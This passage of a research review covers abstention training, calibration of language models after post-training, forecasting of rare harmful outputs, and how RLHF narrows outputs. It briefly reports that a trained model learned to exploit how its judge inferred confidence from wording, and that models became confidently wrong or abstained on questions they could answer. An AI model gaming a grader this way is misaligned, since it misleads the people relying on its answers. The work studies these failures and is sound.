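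Both figures come from the same trained model, with the same weights and knowledge, under different prompts. Success fell only slightly, which means the model mostly abstained when it would have been wrong. In its written working, the model often gave a reason for abstaining, such as a result that contradicted the question or a technique it could not recall. GracefulRL also did better than a rival method that trained the model to state its confidence and then discarded answers whose confidence fell below a cut-off.

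These problems resembled the training data. Arora and colleagues also tested the model on 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, on subjects such as history, medicine and moral dilemmas. These were off-distribution because the abstention training covered only mathematics. They scored the model by F1, which combines the share of its abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. The average F1 rose from 0.472 with a fairly bold prompt to 0.677 with the most cautious one. The ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590.

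Caution therefore carries over to some extent, but the margin is less impressive than it looks. About 45% of the questions are unanswerable, so a model that abstained on everything would score about 0.62 if all the questions were pooled. The effect of the prompt also varied between datasets, and different graders scored the two models. On the other hand, this training encourages a model to abstain on questions that are too hard for it, and the benchmark counts that as a mistake when the question is answerable.

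A third experiment used Minesweeper, in which the player uncovers safe squares and loses by hitting a mine. With no reward for a fallback, a model solved 67.4% of the boards and hit a mine or made an invalid move on 17.0%. With the fallback reward c set to 0.5, it solved 77.4% and made those errors on 6.0%. The first model's errors came mostly in the second half of the game. When few turns were left and the board was unfinished, a safe move earned nothing, while a gamble might still win. Rewarding only success can therefore lead to reckless moves late in the game, which a reward for stopping safely can prevent. Training with ordinary policy gradients and the same value of c again collapsed, and that model neither won nor lost a game.

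### Abstention training in practice

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a similar reward to train a model with about 500 billion parameters on factual questions. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. Before this training, the model almost never abstained, and reinforcement learning cannot reward a response that never occurs. The team therefore began with SFT on the model's own responses, two-thirds of which were abstentions. It then chose questions on which the model's repeated attempts earned different rewards, because the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt earns the same reward.

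Confident errors fell during training, while accuracy on questions that the model knew stayed about the same. Of the questions on which the model abstained after brief reasoning, the share it answered wrongly after long reasoning fell from 41% before training to 12% afterwards. The factual questions made up only about 3% of the reinforcement learning mix, so other training in the same run may have contributed. An earlier version of the reward scored confident and hedged answers separately, but Reflection AI dropped it because the model learned to exploit the way the judge inferred confidence from wording.

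A reward can also train a model to abstain on one kind of question and guess on another. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mix of answerable questions and questions with missing or contradictory information. For an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explained what was missing. For an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0 and "I don't know" earned −1.

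Liang and colleagues added that penalty to prevent needless abstention, and they report better behaviour on unanswerable questions with little loss on answerable ones. But a question about an obscure botanist's birth year has an answer. If the model recognises this, guessing a random year earns at least 0, while admitting it doesn't know earns −1. A model with no idea of the answer gains from abstaining only if the question has at least a 50% chance of being unanswerable, assuming the model can always explain why it is unanswerable. The same training could make a model more honest about faulty questions but less honest about what it doesn't know.

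### When abstention spreads to things the model knows

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of collapse, from 814 training runs. Yue and Vance taught two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer short factual questions or abstain, with the same rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. On one dataset, four of six Qwen runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to every question. The cause was the grading, which compared answers with a short list of accepted wordings and rejected more than a third of the correct ones. These four models had also lost knowledge. When Yue and Vance prevented them from saying "I don't know", only 4% of their answers were right, compared with 26% before training.

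A less visible failure affected only some kinds of question. After training with another language model as a strict judge of its answers, Llama abstained on 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it could name before training, including those of the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. It still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day countries. It could still produce the right answers for the capitals it had stopped naming, since 94% of its answers about them were correct when it could not say "I don't know".

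Yue and Vance traced this to twelve of the 750 training questions. The model had answered all twelve correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of the answers. They then set these twelve verdicts by hand and kept everything else the same. With a grader about as lenient as the answer key, Llama abstained on 5% of the unseen former capitals when all twelve verdicts were favourable and on 90% when all were unfavourable.

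This is an abrupt change in the type of response across very similar questions, and it is larger than the difference in the judges' acceptance rates would suggest. At their strictest setting, four judges accepted 13% to 45% of the correct answers about former states and 54% to 92% of those about present-day states. Llama abstained on 89% to 98% of the questions about former states and 1% to 6% of those about present-day states. The threshold argument predicts that a moderate difference in grading will produce this almost complete switch. If abstaining scores 0.5, a model gets a higher expected score by abstaining on any kind of question for which the grader accepts less than half the answers, and by answering the rest.

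Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss, so a developer would have to break results down by question type to find it. Yue and Vance also tested a way to avoid it. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model and rewarded the most common one if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, they rewarded only abstention. On average, this worked about as well as training with the answer key, none of its 18 runs collapsed, and the models kept about nine in ten of the former capitals. It worked less well for Qwen on one trivia dataset, where the model was overconfident and its answers were right only half the time even when 29 of the 32 samples agreed.

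### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

To abstain selectively, a model needs some internal signal of whether it is likely to be right. Yue and Vance found that their models had this signal before abstention training, so training mainly taught them to act on it. The untrained model chose which questions to answer at least as well as the trained models did when it sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where they disagreed most. A simple formula fitted to the untrained model's internal activity did about as well as training with the answer key, or better.

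*Do I Know This Entity?*, a 2024 paper by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, identified part of an internal signal for whether a model can recall facts about a named subject. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many separate patterns called features. In Google's Gemma 2 models, some features were active when the prompt named a film, city or athlete that the model could recall facts about, and others were active when it named one that the model could not. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names made the chat model decline questions about familiar ones, while strengthening the features for familiar names made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The researchers had found these features using the base model, which suggests that it already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones and that fine-tuning linked this distinction to declining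 to answer.

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku may come to answer a question or decline. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default when a user asks a question, but a familiar name activates "known answer" features that suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

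A model can confabulate when a name is familiar enough to suppress its default "I don't know" response but the model has not learned the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. With the default suppressed, the model still has to write something, so it produces the continuation that its pretraining makes most plausible.

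On this account, the risk of a confident falsehood is greatest when a model is asked for the birth year of a botanist whose name appears often in the pretraining data but whose birth year hardly ever does. The model may correctly abstain on a botanist it has never encountered and correctly give the birth year of a famous one. The change from a correct answer to a confident falsehood could be abrupt, because two questions about the same botanist contain the same name, and that name suppresses the warning in both. Neither study measured how sharply the suppression sets in as names become more familiar, and Anthropic traced the mechanism in detail for only a few prompts.

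## Whether a model's confidence still warns of errors

When a model answers a question instead of abstaining, readers can still use its confidence to decide which answers to check. If training makes its confidence the same for every answer, readers lose that warning, even if accuracy falls no faster than before. Most studies find that post-training makes confidence less reliable. The size of the effect depends on the training method and on how researchers measure confidence. Few tests use unfamiliar inputs.

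### Measuring confidence

Token probability is the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer. In a multiple-choice test, it is the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, researchers often average it over all the tokens. To measure agreement between samples, a researcher asks the same question many times and counts how many answers mean the same thing. If 35 of 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I am 80% sure."

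These measures can give different results, so a finding for one may not hold for another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users see only the text, so they depend on stated confidence and hedged wording. Token probabilities are useful mainly to developers and to software that decides when to trust a model.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

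ECE = Σ ( n_b / N ) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 of them right, which is 70%. It gives another 40 with 50% confidence and gets 18 right, which is 45%. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence gives a useful warning of errors. This model got 60 of its 100 answers right, so it could reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer 60% confidence, but those scores would not help readers identify the 40 wrong answers. AUROC measures the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about which answers are right and 1 when it separates right from wrong perfectly. The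 example model's original confidences give an AUROC of about 0.63. Adding five points to every confidence would change its ECE but not its AUROC.

### From GPT-4 to current models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem widely known. On a subset of MMLU exam questions, the probability the base model gave an answer option closely matched how often that option was right. After post-training, the match was much worse. Average accuracy on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tested did not change, so a large change in ability is probably not the cause. The comparison covers all of post-training, not just safety training.

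Developers of more recent models have published little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine such releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

Outsiders can compare the base and tuned versions of open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU. They ran each tuned model with and without its chat template, the standard layout that separates user text from assistant text. Without the template, the tuned models' ECE was on average 0.13 higher than the base models'. The template added about 0.03 more. Calibration worsened much more in some models than in others. From the base model to the tuned model with its template, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from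 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. The tuned models were again worse calibrated than the base models, but the base models were already poor, with ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52. These figures look extreme partly because the models had to rate all four options, three of them wrong. A model that gave every option 90% would have an ECE of 0.65, close to what several of the tuned models scored. The base models' stated confidence was therefore already an unreliable warning of errors before fine-tuning.

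### Scoring the same answers with the base model

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, compared a chat model's confidence in its answers to factual questions with its base model's confidence in the same answers. They fed the chat model's answers to the base model and used the base model's average token probability as its confidence. The results below are calibration errors on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

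| Chat model | TriviaQA, chat model's confidence | TriviaQA, base model's confidence | Natural Questions, chat model's confidence | Natural Questions, base model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Olmo2 7B Instruct | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

The base model's confidence was better in every case. The answers were the same, so the improvement cannot come from a difference in accuracy. But an error of 0.25 is large, and someone who relied on the base model's scores for Natural Questions would often trust wrong answers.

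Averaging token probabilities may explain part of this. Suppose a model invents a name four tokens long. It gives the first token a probability of 10% and each of the others 90%, because the rest of the name is easy to predict from its beginning. The average is 70%, although the model had only about a 7% chance of writing that name.

Olmo2's developers released the model at several points in its training, so Tan and colleagues could also follow calibration from stage to stage. These are the errors on TriviaQA:

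| Olmo2 7B after | Token probability | Stated confidence | Agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| DPO | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Calibration measured by token probability got worse at each stage, with most of the decline occurring by the end of SFT. On the other two measures, calibration improved after SFT, so a user who asked the model how sure it was would have got slightly better information from the finished model. None of these stages trained on safety data alone, so the figures do not show how much safety training contributed.

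### Why supervised and reward training may differ

SFT and pretraining share a loss that punishes misplaced confidence. Suppose that on some kind of question, a model's favourite answer is right 60% of the time, and let q be the probability it gives to that answer. If we treat all other answers as one alternative, the average loss is

−0.6 · log q − 0.4 · log(1 − q)

If a model chooses between two answers and its favourite is right 60% of the time, its expected log loss is 0.696 when it gives the favourite a probability of 0.7, and reaches its minimum of 0.673 when that probability is 0.6. Training on this loss therefore pulls the model's confidence towards its real accuracy. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model instead does best by always giving its favourite answer. Repeated samples then all agree but are right only 60% of the time. If the training recipe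 includes a KL penalty, it holds the model back from this extreme.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, turned this idea into a theory of when agreement between samples is calibrated. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of a certain simple kind, such as "lower the probability of the most likely answer whenever it is 70%", would reduce its loss. They argued, without a full proof, that pretraining finds such adjustments when they are easy to learn. To make one, the model must predict roughly how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. This is plausible when the question asks for the capital of France, but not when it requires a long calculation.

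More than 650 experiments tested the theory, drawing 50 answers to each question. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Written reasoning also made models poorly calibrated on mathematics, even base models. On school word problems, a base model was underconfident because its most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples.

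In one of their comparisons, a Mistral 7B model stayed fairly well calibrated after SFT but became much less so after DPO. Tan and colleagues, however, found substantial miscalibration in Olmo2 after SFT alone. The findings are hard to compare because the models had different training data, and because Tan's measure of agreement is a rescaled measure of how varied the answers are, not a direct estimate of the chance of being right. The theory also allows for both results, because it predicts good calibration only on questions like those in the training data. SFT on conversations therefore need not keep a model calibrated on trivia.

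In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They took Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further on the same seven tasks with SFT, reinforcement learning or DPO. For open-ended tasks, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to "Yes" over "No" when judging its own answer. SFT cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88, while the other two methods made confidence less reliable. The training data covered the same tasks as the test, so this is evidence about familiar inputs.

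Reinforcement learning damages only some uses of confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) used SFT and reinforcement learning to train separate versions of one Qwen2.5 model on the same mathematics problems. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured a few next tokens. Before reasoning began, the reinforcement learning version's confidence had an average AUROC of 0.32, which is worse than chance, as the model tended to be more confident on problems it went on to fail. The SFT version scored 0.53 and the starting model 0.59.

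The order reversed when confidence was measured after reasoning. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the most confident 10% and took a vote among them. This raised the reinforcement learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, compared with a vote among all the solutions, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4%. So the reinforcement learning model's confidence was a poor guide to which problems were hard but a good guide to which of its finished solutions to doubt. All the tests were in mathematics, and the starting model was already instruction-tuned.

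### Graded confidence and confidence with two peaks

A model's confidence can be too high and still help readers anticipate errors. A model could be 20 points too confident at every level of difficulty and still become steadily less confident as questions get harder. A reader who knew this could subtract 20 points from its stated confidence. But the warning disappears abruptly if confidence jumps from low to high over a small change in the chance of being right.

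Xie and colleagues report this pattern in several open models. Confidence stayed close to zero where accuracy was low, then rose sharply to nearly one once accuracy passed a certain level. Just past that level, a model might appear certain of answers that are right only slightly more than half the time. They attribute the jump to reinforcement learning, which favours any answer with even a slight advantage. Their retraining experiment supports this, but they did not test the base models, so it is unclear how gradually confidence rose with accuracy before post-training.

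*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 new four-option questions and had them state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. It scored them by the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875.

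Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, tied for the best result among the models. Its confidence was spread over the whole range, and its more confident answers were more often right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Nearly all its confidence percentages were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on questions about the exact wording of famous books. This clustering would do no harm if almost all the answers in the upper group were correct.

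How well a model's confidence matched its accuracy seems to have depended heavily on the type of question. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on questions whose answers no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. But it was often confident and wrong on questions such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. These errors resemble the failures on familiar names, where a model knows the subject well but has not learned the detail.

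All 15 models had been through post-training, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues cannot say whether post-training caused the two peaks. Their results show that a heavily fine-tuned model can still have graded confidence. Model size is one likely influence, since the larger model did better within each family and generation.

### Evidence from less familiar inputs

Most of this evidence comes from standard benchmarks such as TriviaQA, MMLU and school mathematics. A low score on Natural Questions does not show that its questions are unlike the training data. The calibration studies therefore show mainly that chat models are too confident on ordinary questions.

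SimpleQA comes closer to a test of unfamiliar facts, because its creators chose questions that were hard for earlier GPT models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models answering directly were well calibrated on it too, while instruction-tuned models were less reliably calibrated. When a base model does not know an obscure fact, its samples apparently scatter over many answers, which is a useful warning. This is some of the best evidence that post-training removes a warning when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, although detecting that warning requires asking the question dozens of times.

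A base model's confidence should fail to warn of errors on other kinds of question. Nakkiran and colleagues expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. If most people repeat the same error, a base model's samples may agree on it. Post-training may help, since OpenAI found that it greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, but OpenAI did not report calibration on that test.

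An older study, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020), tested BERT and RoBERTa, early language models fine-tuned for narrow tasks, on data from new domains. Their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of simpler models. Rescaling the models' probabilities was the most effective correction on familiar data, but training the models to be less certain worked better on unfamiliar data.

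Adding irrelevant text to a prompt can lower accuracy without lowering confidence. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but was not. The passage, typically 37 words long, lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Yet on average the models rated the altered problems as easier than the originals. Their answers over five attempts were also about as consistent as on the originals.

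A small change in the input therefore caused a sizeable loss of accuracy, while the available warning signs either didn't change or changed in the wrong direction. However, Akimitsu had the models choose the most probable token at each step, so repeated answers were likely to agree even when a model's confidence was low. The experiment also included no base models, which might have been misled just as easily.

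### Restoring the warning

Post-training often preserves the information a model needs for good calibration. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from the chat model's final internal state to the base model's, then calculated confidence from the result, leaving the chat model's answers unchanged. On TriviaQA, this reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.17 to 0.04, almost as low as when the base model scored the answers. Training the map required example questions but not their correct answers.

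The linear map also worked on new question sets, where its error barely increased on average. Temperature scaling, which uses correct answers to fit a single number that flattens or sharpens the probabilities, did better on Natural Questions when fitted to that set, with an error of 0.05. When Tan and colleagues fitted it on one question set and applied it to another, its error rose by an average of 0.09. A correction that works very well on familiar questions may therefore work poorly on others. The linear map has so far been tested only on factual and multiple-choice questions, and it requires access to the base model.

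Another repair is the SFT that Xie and colleagues added after reinforcement learning. They put it to practical use by having the model look up a document only when its confidence was low. The model got 95% of the possible gain in accuracy on TriviaQA while looking up documents for 58% of the questions.

Changing the prompt can also help. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked. Attributing the answer to the user before asking for a rating made the rating more accurate, with no retraining.

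*DiCal* (2026), which describes another method for correcting a model's confidence after training, cautions that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong. Even with perfect calibration, one in ten answers given with 90% confidence is wrong.

### Forecasting rare failures

Developers need a different kind of warning, about failures too rare to appear in their tests. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably miss the failure, but it will occur about a hundred times in ten billion uses. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried to make these failures easier to forecast.

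They built on a method by Jones and colleagues. It gives each test prompt a risk score, such as a rescaled probability of a harmful answer, and extends the trend in the highest scores. Suppose one prompt in 100 scores above 2, one in 1,000 above 3 and one in 10,000 above 4. Prompts become ten times rarer with each extra point, so the method predicts that one in a million will score above 6. If S(τ) is the share of prompts that score above τ, the method assumes that log S(τ) is close to a straight line, aτ + b, for high scores.

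The forecast fails if the worst prompts are of a rare kind missing from the test. This is a form of abrupt failure, because risk rises smoothly over everything the developer has seen and then far exceeds the trend. Schwarzer and Niekum found this with real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of a reply beginning with an offensive word.

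Ordinary safety training may not solve this. If it lowers every risk score by the same factor, the worst cases become less risky but deviate just as much from the pattern of the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, measured how far the forecast from the test set was from the worst scores in the deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. They allowed only changes that would lower a score, so that the model would not become predictable by becoming more dangerous.

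In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. In a maze with rare traps, the factor was 14, about the same as for ordinary reward training. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method cut the error for a small Qwen3 model by a median factor of 3.3. The model can learn from rare inputs only if the large training set contains some of them, so there is less reason to expect accurate forecasts for a kind of prompt the developers never collected.

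## How reward training narrows outputs and sharpens switches between them

Xie and colleagues attributed sudden jumps in confidence to reinforcement learning, because it favours any answer with even a slight advantage. The exact solution to the RLHF objective shows how much a slight advantage can matter.

### The best policy under the RLHF objective

For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the answer probabilities π(y) that maximise

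Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model π₀. At the maximum, shifting a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so every answer must have the same marginal value. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) turns this into a condition. The quantity

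r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z, the sum of π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. A short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) confirms that no other policy does as well. It rewrites the objective as β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). Only the second term depends on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise.

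So each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a model can give three answers:

| Answer | Probability before training | Reward | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.0 | 59.8% | 92.5% |
| B | 30% | 0.8 | 29.4% | 7.5% |
| C | 20% | 0.2 | 10.8% | 0.01% |

At β = 0.1, the three weights before division by Z are 0.5 · e¹⁰ ≈ 11,013, 0.3 · e⁸ ≈ 894 and 0.2 · e² ≈ 1.5. Answer B is nearly as good as answer A, but its share falls from 30% to about 7.5%. At β = 0.01, its share would be about one in 800 million.

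GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that when the KL penalty's weight, β, is small, the optimal solution to the training objective itself lacks variety, so a better training algorithm would not prevent the loss. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer keeps a probability above zero. Both papers use the same formula but define collapse differently. The proof rules out only probabilities of exactly zero, and a user would almost never see an answer with a one-in-800-million chance.

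*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the first term of the objective. Maximising average reward favours putting all the probability on the best answer. The KL penalty counteracts this, but its effect can be weak even when the best answer starts out rare. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) implies that an answer with an initial probability of 10% ends up with at least 94% if its reward is at least 0.5 higher than every other answer's and β is 0.1.

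When two answers have equal rewards, however, the exponential factors cancel, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. Equal rewards are common when the reward is a simple check that gives every correct answer the same score. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering β then doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

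### From narrow outputs to sharp switches

The same formula describes how suddenly a model changes its answer. Take two answers that are equally likely before training, and let g be the reward of the first minus the reward of the second. If they are the only options, the best policy gives the first answer with probability

1 / ( 1 + exp( −g / β ) )

| Reward gap g | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
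| −0.3 | 43% | 5% | almost 0% |
| −0.1 | 48% | 27% | 0.005% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 73% | 99.995% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 95% | almost 100% |

Raising the probability of a response from 10% to 90% takes an increase in g of about 4.4β. Suppose a model is asked about increasingly obscure botanists, and the advantage of "I don't know" over a definite answer rises by 0.1 with each question. At β = 1, the model would take about 44 questions to go from mostly answering to mostly abstaining. At β = 0.1, it would take four or five, and at β = 0.01, the change could happen between one question and the next.

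If the reference model prefers one answer, the switch point moves. With initial probabilities q₁ and q₂, the two answers become equally likely when g = β · ln( q₂ / q₁ ). An answer that starts at 1%, against 99% for the other, needs a reward lead of 4.6 to reach that point at β = 1 but only 0.46 at β = 0.1. Besides making the switch steeper, a small β therefore lets a modest reward lead overturn what the model learned in pretraining.

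This formula implies an abrupt failure only under three assumptions. First, training must get close to the best policy. Second, the reward gap must pass through the switching point as inputs change, because away from that point a small β makes the model steadier. Third, the formula must also hold on unfamiliar prompts. It covers only the prompts used in training, so on an unfamiliar prompt the network may switch more or less steeply than the formula predicts.

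### Diversity before and after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues also measured the variety of summaries produced by the models they used to study generalisation. The SFT model and the RLHF model each generated 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. The researchers scored each set of summaries by the number of distinct word sequences, the distance between numerical representations of the summaries' meaning, and how often sentences from different summaries contradicted rather than implied each other.

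RLHF summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than SFT summaries, but the two did not differ meaningfully on the contradiction measure. When the researchers compared summaries of different posts, using one per post, the RLHF model's were only slightly less varied than the SFT model's. Most of the narrowing was therefore among summaries of the same post, though summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike.

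Best-of-16 sampling also uses the reward model, but on the first two measures its outputs varied across inputs about as much as those of SFT, or more, so the reward model alone does not explain the drift. The comparison separates the effect of RLHF from that of SFT only for summaries. In early tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences, possibly because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

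Higher KL penalties gave less varied summaries when they tried β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. This is their most awkward result for the theory, because a larger β should hold the model closer to the SFT model and so preserve more variety. They offer no explanation. Training may have stopped well short of the best policy. If so, the formula describes the direction in which the objective pushes a model but not where a particular model ends up, and a small β is weak evidence that a real model switches sharply.

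### A claim about RLHF based on a supervised model

Kirk and colleagues describe the drift across inputs as the first rigorous evidence for an idea from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. In the post, the pseudonymous researcher janus compared an OpenAI base model with the fine-tuned text-davinci-002. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the fine-tuned model concentrated its probability on 97. OpenAI had been unclear about how it trained the model, and janus speculated about a connection with RLHF.

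OpenAI later revealed that it had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, not RLHF, and janus added a correction to the post's introduction. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply written at the AI company Conjecture, people continued to associate mode collapse with RLHF, and several later posts took the connection for granted.

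The reply tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found that it did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model did not consistently spread its probability more widely than the fine-tuned models. The researchers' explanation was that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model's distribution close to that of the model it started from, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty.

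Commenters objected to the evidence, partly because the researchers had first compared against the wrong base model, which they later corrected. A more serious objection was that they measured how widely probability was spread over the next token, which can stay wide even when every story ends the same way. The commenter's example was an early OpenAI model trained too far towards positive sentiment, whose stories kept ending in wedding parties. The same commenter found text-davinci-003 much harder to steer in poetry than text-davinci-002. After OpenAI published GPT-4's calibration results, the researchers acknowledged that RLHF had concentrated the model's probabilities in that case, but they still saw no strong argument that RLHF narrows outputs more than supervised fine-tuning does.

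The objection about next tokens has merit, since Kirk and colleagues found their large effect by comparing whole summaries. But their experiment started from an SFT model, so it could not show how much variety SFT had already removed.

### Which stage narrows a model

Researchers can now follow variety from stage to stage in open models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* covers the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. The figures below are changes in the average distance in meaning between answers, as a percentage of the base model's:

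| Olmo 3 branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both main branches, SFT removed more variety than any other training stage. The Think branch lost more at that stage than the Instruct branch, probably because its examples came from just two models, while the Instruct branch learned from a broader mix. The Instruct figures need careful interpretation because that branch started from the Think model after SFT and regained some of the variety the Think model had lost.

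The models in the last row kept nearly all of their variety, even though they had reinforcement learning directly from the base model and Olmo 3's recipe has no KL penalty (β = 0). Training without the penalty therefore does not always cause total collapse. One reason may be that a checkable reward gives all correct answers the same score, so it doesn't favor one over another. Another may be that training ended long before it reached the best policy. But *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) notes that such training frequently lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, even as single attempts improve.

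Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When the Olmo 3 researchers looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but just 38% on short programming tasks. In story writing, the finished models lost about 63% of their variety, but a judge preferred their stories to the base model's over 97% of the time.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, provide more evidence that the data matter. They measured the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match and divided it by the same probability for human answers. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. On survey questions, three of their four instruction-tuned models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough SFT on real survey responses, the median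 ratios for all four were close to 1. On programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, some models started out more varied than the human solutions, and SFT also moved them towards the human level.

SFT can therefore narrow or widen a model's outputs, depending on the examples. Training on one polished answer per question teaches the model a narrow distribution.

### Why labellers' tastes sharpen a model

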